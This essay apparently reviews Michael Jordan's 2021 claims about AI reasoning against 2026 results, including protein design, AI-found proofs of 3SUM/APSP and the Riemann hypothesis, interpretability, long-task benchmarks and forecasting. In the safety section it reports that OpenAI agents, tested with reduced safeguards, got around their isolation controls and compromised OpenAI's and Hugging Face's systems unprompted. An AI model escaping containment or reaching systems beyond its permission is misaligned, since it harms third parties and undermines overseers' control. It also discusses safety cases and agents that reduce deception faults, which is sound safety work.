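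The laboratory results are good but not the best available. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that 35 of 322 designs bound (10.9%), with at least one success for each of five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, though separate experiments are only roughly comparable. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates for the first round. In a second round, GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound. On a computer benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8%.

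General models also do research on AI itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data meant to reduce a fault without greatly reducing the model's general ability. Their best methods worked on all ten faults, carried over to a test the agents had not trained for, and helped models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

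There is now a precedent for building a general system first and then giving it engineering problems, which Jordan said history lacked. In the ultrasound story, Jordan found the flaw by reading an old study and comparing two machines, and he worried that a medical system can't put a statistician in every clinic. A general model could make the same comparison in every clinic, if someone had recorded which machine the study used.

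The argument from sufficiency has held up better. Both projects gave the models a measurable target. One project could test whether a protein binds, and Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already covered. Deciding who should get the faster road, or whether a frightened parent should hear about a harmless spot, requires choosing what to aim for. A protein that binds is also still far from being a medicine that a regulator has approved and a hospital can afford.

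### Safety as an engineering problem

Jordan, who blames the Hugging Face break-in on bad engineering, told Cerf that OpenAI had been running "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives a somewhat different account, in which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to test how dangerous they could be in cyberattacks. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

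Jordan's comparison with chemical engineering needs a correction. Chemical engineers do set off explosions on purpose, inside vessels built to hold the blast, to learn how a dust or gas behaves. Testing a dangerous model is defensible for the same reason. OpenAI's containment did not hold, which is still an engineering failure, and Jordan and the company hardly disagree about that.

He is less friendly towards the field that works on such failures, and told the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk that "AI safety" is a buzzword. Yet he also said it isn't bad to build systems nobody understands, as long as engineers put other systems around them. His example is a bank whose model refuses someone a loan. The bank could show the applicant 50 similar people, some of whom got the loan, and let the applicant see what differed, instead of explaining how the model works internally. This is useful,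 though the difference the applicant notices may not be the one that affected the model's decision. Much of the work called AI safety consists of building such surrounding systems.

OpenAI has since borrowed the safety case from older engineering fields. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of running a system is acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Such runs train the most capable models by trial and reward. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made safety cases part of a wider set of defences,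 from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release.

Jordan's economics is relevant here because the company that wants to continue a training run also writes the case for continuing it. The 2025 paper gives the example of a regulator that tests self-driving cars from companies that know more about their cars than it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe cars, costs a company €10 million, and opens a market worth €1 billion. A company that knows its car is unsafe still expects to gain 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = €40 million by submitting it. A stricter test would help, but so would a higher price, because the company would expect to lose money if the test cost more than €50 million. Jordan describes menus of such prices and payoffs, designed so that a company does best by acting on what it privately knows. The calculation is harder for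 a frontier model because nobody knows how likely an unsafe model is to pass, and much of the loss from a mistake would fall on people outside the deal.

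## The claim that the systems do not reason

Jordan's third claim is about what the systems can do, so readers can test it against later systems, unlike his views on naming or research priorities. As The Institute prints it, the claim has four parts. The systems "do not involve high-level reasoning or thought". They don't form "the kinds of semantic representations and inferences that humans are capable of", roughly an internal grasp of what words refer to and conclusions drawn from it. They do not "formulate and pursue long-term goals". And Jordan expects that, for the foreseeable future, computers will not match people's "ability to reason abstractly about real-world situations".

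The part about the foreseeable future is the only forecast and the only part that Pretz quotes directly. The rest is her paraphrase of Jordan's description of the systems that existed in 2021, so systems built in 2026 cannot make it false.

That description was mostly fair in 2021. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that the model added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about 80% of three-digit sums and about a tenth of five-digit sums right. Anyone who understood how to carry would do better. GPT-3 also had no goal beyond continuing the text it was given. The description fits DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero less well, because it looked many moves ahead in chess, though its designers had chosen its goal. The part about representations was hard to judge, since researchers had few tools for looking inside a network as large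 as GPT-3.

### A proof that experts thought impossible

The clearest evidence on reasoning since then comes from mathematics. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster methods for two textbook problems and credited the discovery to Claude, Anthropic's language model.

3SUM is the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 6, for example, −7, 1 and 6 do. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps for n numbers. A better method sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two markers inwards from the ends to look for a pair that brings the total to zero, which takes about n² steps. The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two junctions in a road network, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps for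 n junctions. Over decades, researchers had made small improvements to the speed of both methods but had never lowered the exponents. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

This has no practical use yet. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1.6% less than n², and the method has enormous fixed overhead. But many experts had believed that the exponents couldn't be reduced at all, and had used that belief to explain why progress on dozens of other problems seemed to have stalled. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, includes a note drafted two years earlier. Its writer shared the belief about both problems, but conceded that the evidence was mostly that many people had tried and failed.

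The method works through an intermediate problem involving N people, N jobs and a much smaller number D of skills. Given a list of person–job pairs, the computer must count, for each pair, the skills that the person has and the job needs. Doing this for all pairs at once amounts to multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), one of people by skills and one of skills by jobs. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and APSP into problems of this kind, mainly to argue that the intermediate problem was hard.

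Let D be 10,000, and let the list contain N²/√D pairs, which is one in every hundred. Checking the listed pairs one at a time takes N²/100 × 10,000 = 100N² steps. Fast matrix multiplication fills in the whole table in slightly more than N² steps, but most of the entries are counts nobody asked for. The new method needs about N²/D^0.063, or 0.56N², leaving out constant factors. So it takes less time than writing out the full table would. (The theorem guarantees that saving only if N is at least D¹⁸, here 10⁷², so no recruitment agency need apply.)

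Fast matrix multiplication depends on algebraic shortcuts. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If you cut large matrices into quarters and keep dividing the quarters the same way, you save multiplications at every level. The calculation forms a tree with the multiplications at the tips of its branches. In 1982, Don Coppersmith built a tree like this from a different shortcut, Arnold Schönhage's, which computes two small matrix products at once.

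Claude's idea was to cut off every branch that feeds only unwanted counts. Each count depends on many tips, but it has only one to itself and shares the others with many other counts. Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that the whole list needs only about N²/D^(1/18) tips. Each addition that prepares the tips uses only one of the two tables, so the computer can do it once and reuse the result. Without this reuse, the additions might take more work than the pruning saves.

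This appears to be high-level reasoning, at least if the phrase means drawing inferences from abstractions. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as the claim that the count of primes up to n differs from a simple random estimate by no more than roughly √n. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it "working with Claude", as he put it in his announcement (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers had confirmed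 that the code proves the standard statement and run the proof through several independent checkers.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, objects that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the model for months, and that it could not have done the work alone. That seems right, and it is consistent with Jordan's view, since he followed his forecast by saying that people would need "well-thought-out interactions of humans and computers" to solve pressing problems. But the objection doesn't apply to every result. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's long collaboration with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

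Nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. The 3SUM proof is much better evidence about abstraction, because people can follow it and identify the idea behind it.

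### Looking inside

A proof shows what a model can produce, but Jordan's remark about representations concerns how the model produces it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by asking a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Reaching the answer, Austin, takes two steps unless the model has memorised that Dallas and Austin go together in such sentences.

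To find out, the researchers built an easier-to-read stand-in for the model, in which each part responds to something recognisable, and traced how the parts influenced one another. Parts connected with Texas became active between the question and the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity in the original model with California activity, it answered "Sacramento". So the model had been using the state as an intermediate step, which is a small inference from what the words refer to.

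The model may not reason as humans do, however. When it added 36 and 59, it estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so the Dallas result may not generalise.

Jordan has since softened this claim somewhat. In Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), he said that where many people agree, a language model can amplify what they have in common and "create some abstractions that characterize that".

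### Long tasks and real situations

Jordan's remark about goals has held up worst. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time. GPT-3 could complete tasks that take a person a few seconds, and the best model of early 2025 could complete tasks that take about 50 minutes. That length had been doubling roughly every seven months, a rate that would have brought it to nearly seven hours by December 2026. Models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

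Task difficulty here is measured by how long the work takes a human, and a model may take far less time. Finishing half of the tasks is also a low bar for anyone who relies on the work. But an agent can't complete a day's programming by adding one plausible word after another with no regard to where the text is heading. It has to set intermediate goals, notice when one has failed and try something else.

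Jordan could still say that people supply the goal. They usually do supply the final goal, but not the steps towards it. For example, nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

The forecast was about real-world situations, which have no proof checker. Forecasting tournaments come close to testing it. Entrants put probabilities on questions such as whether a government will fall by a given date, and are scored once the outcome is known. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

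Metaculus normally scores entrants by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On that scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to giving the true outcome 61% when the rival gave it 50%. A 0.26-point lead corresponds to giving it about 50.1% when the rival gave it 50%.

Jordan could defend his claim by pointing to the word "abstractly", because a forecaster can do well by looking up how often similar things have happened before. Matching professionals on questions with a clear answer and a deadline also doesn't show that bots can match them on, say, how to reorganise a hospital. Still, he wrote that computers would not match people for the foreseeable future, and seven years later the best bots match professionals at forecasting, which consists of reasoning about real situations under uncertainty. If he meant something narrower, the profile contains no explanation of it.

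### Where the models are still poor

Choosing what to work on is much harder for them. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Chance is 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done no better than chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below it.

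The labels are experts' opinions and can be wrong, whereas Lean checks whether a proof is valid. But if models could judge research as well as they can prove theorems, one would expect them to agree with experts more often than they do.

Jordan puts more weight on confidence, and in his 2025 paper he stresses how poorly language models convey uncertainty. A forecaster is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the things they call 90% likely turn out to be true. Jordan told Thriving on Overload that a language model tends to be "oversure" and then completely changes its mind in the same conversation. He said humans are much better at knowing when they are sure.

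That is too generous to humans, who are often overconfident too. The Metaculus result also complicates the complaint, because a logarithmic score heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. A bot that gives 1% to something that then happens loses far more than it could have gained by being right, so bots that tie with professionals can't be wildly overconfident. But these bots are forecasting systems built around language models, and a person who asks a chatbot about a rash isn't using such a system.

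### "Merely imitating"

At the start of the profile, Pretz attributes to Jordan the view that AI systems are "merely imitating human intelligence, not engaging deeply and creatively". Emily Bender and her co-authors made a similar criticism in a March 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Aaronson used the phrase in his headline as a joke, but many readers didn't realize he was joking.

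"Imitating" fairly describes a language model's first training, in which it learns to predict the next word that somebody wrote. That doesn't mean the finished model can only copy, because a model that has to predict the last line of many worked sums will do better if it can do arithmetic.

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best reason for distrusting behaviour as evidence of intelligence in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The Turing test counts a machine as intelligent if a judge exchanging typed messages can't tell it from a person. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into the time allowed. Their machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way as the current one and sends the next line. It would pass the test, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the programmers had done all the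 thinking.

Block's machine shows that the right behaviour can come from the wrong process. No real model works this way, because the table of conversations would be far too big. Suppose a conversation runs to 300 words, with only two sensible choices for each word. That gives 2³⁰⁰ conversations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the visible universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with a few trillion adjustable numbers can't store that many conversations, so it has to work its replies out somehow.

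New proofs are also hard to explain as look-up. Block's programmers would have had to write down the 3SUM proof before the machine could find it, and nobody had. If Claude had only repeated the prevailing expert opinion, it would have replied that there was probably no such method.

It did put the proof together largely from parts that other people had made. The reductions and the matrix algorithm came from the existing literature. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say they had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. Vassilevska Williams later gave two publicly available Claude models her former student's unpublished notes on the approach, Coppersmith's 1982 paper, and a paper containing closely related conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. Without the notes, neither succeeded in three attempts, and in one attempt the model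 concluded that the approach probably could not produce a refutation.

So those two models could carry out a good plan but not come up with one, which fits the poor results on TASTE. The unreleased model that found the original proof presumably had no access to the notes, so it must have found the approach itself. Human mathematicians also build on other people's papers, and nobody says they are merely imitating when they combine old ideas into a result the field had thought impossible. The experiment better supports Jordan's more recent argument that a person who uses a language model draws on the work of a huge number of people.

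### From "we don't have that" to "who cares"

In 2019 Jordan called on researchers to retire the Turing test. This fit his view that imitating people was the wrong goal, and it also meant that a convincing chatbot would not have counted against him. In May 2026, when asked about the term "AGI", he conceded to Machine Learning Street Talk that the old AI problem had in some ways been solved, if one defined it as narrowly as Turing's test does.

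His view of thought in computers has softened as well. In the 2021 profile he said flatly that there was no intelligent thought in computers. In August 2025 he told Thriving on Overload, "I don't know if we have thought in a computer." He still leaned towards no, because the machines made all kinds of errors and because, in his opinion, nobody understands human thought well enough to say that a machine has it. Both reasons are weaker than they look, since people also make all kinds of errors while thinking, and the lack of understanding he describes would also prevent anyone from ruling out thought in a machine.

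In the May 2026 interview, Jordan described the supply-chain software he saw at Amazon around 2000, which predicted such things as whether a ship in the Indian Ocean would be late. He replied "Who cares?" to the question of whether the whole system understands transport and logistics, since it reduces uncertainty and lets people plan. He was talking about this software, not a chatbot, but he added that researchers don't know what "understanding" means and don't need the word.

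This position replaces the 2021 claim that the systems lack high-level thought, because someone who thinks the question has no clear meaning and no practical importance can't also assert that claim as a finding. The change doesn't weaken the engineering argument, since a city needs to coordinate its traffic whether or not the software understands roads. It also doesn't support the forecast, because one can measure whether a system matches people at a task without mentioning understanding.

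"Who cares?" also suits some systems better than others. If the shipping software makes an error, the ship arrives on a different day and the engineers correct the model. An agent that works alone for a day may meet situations nobody tested, so it matters a good deal whether it understands what its user wants or has only learned what usually gets approval.
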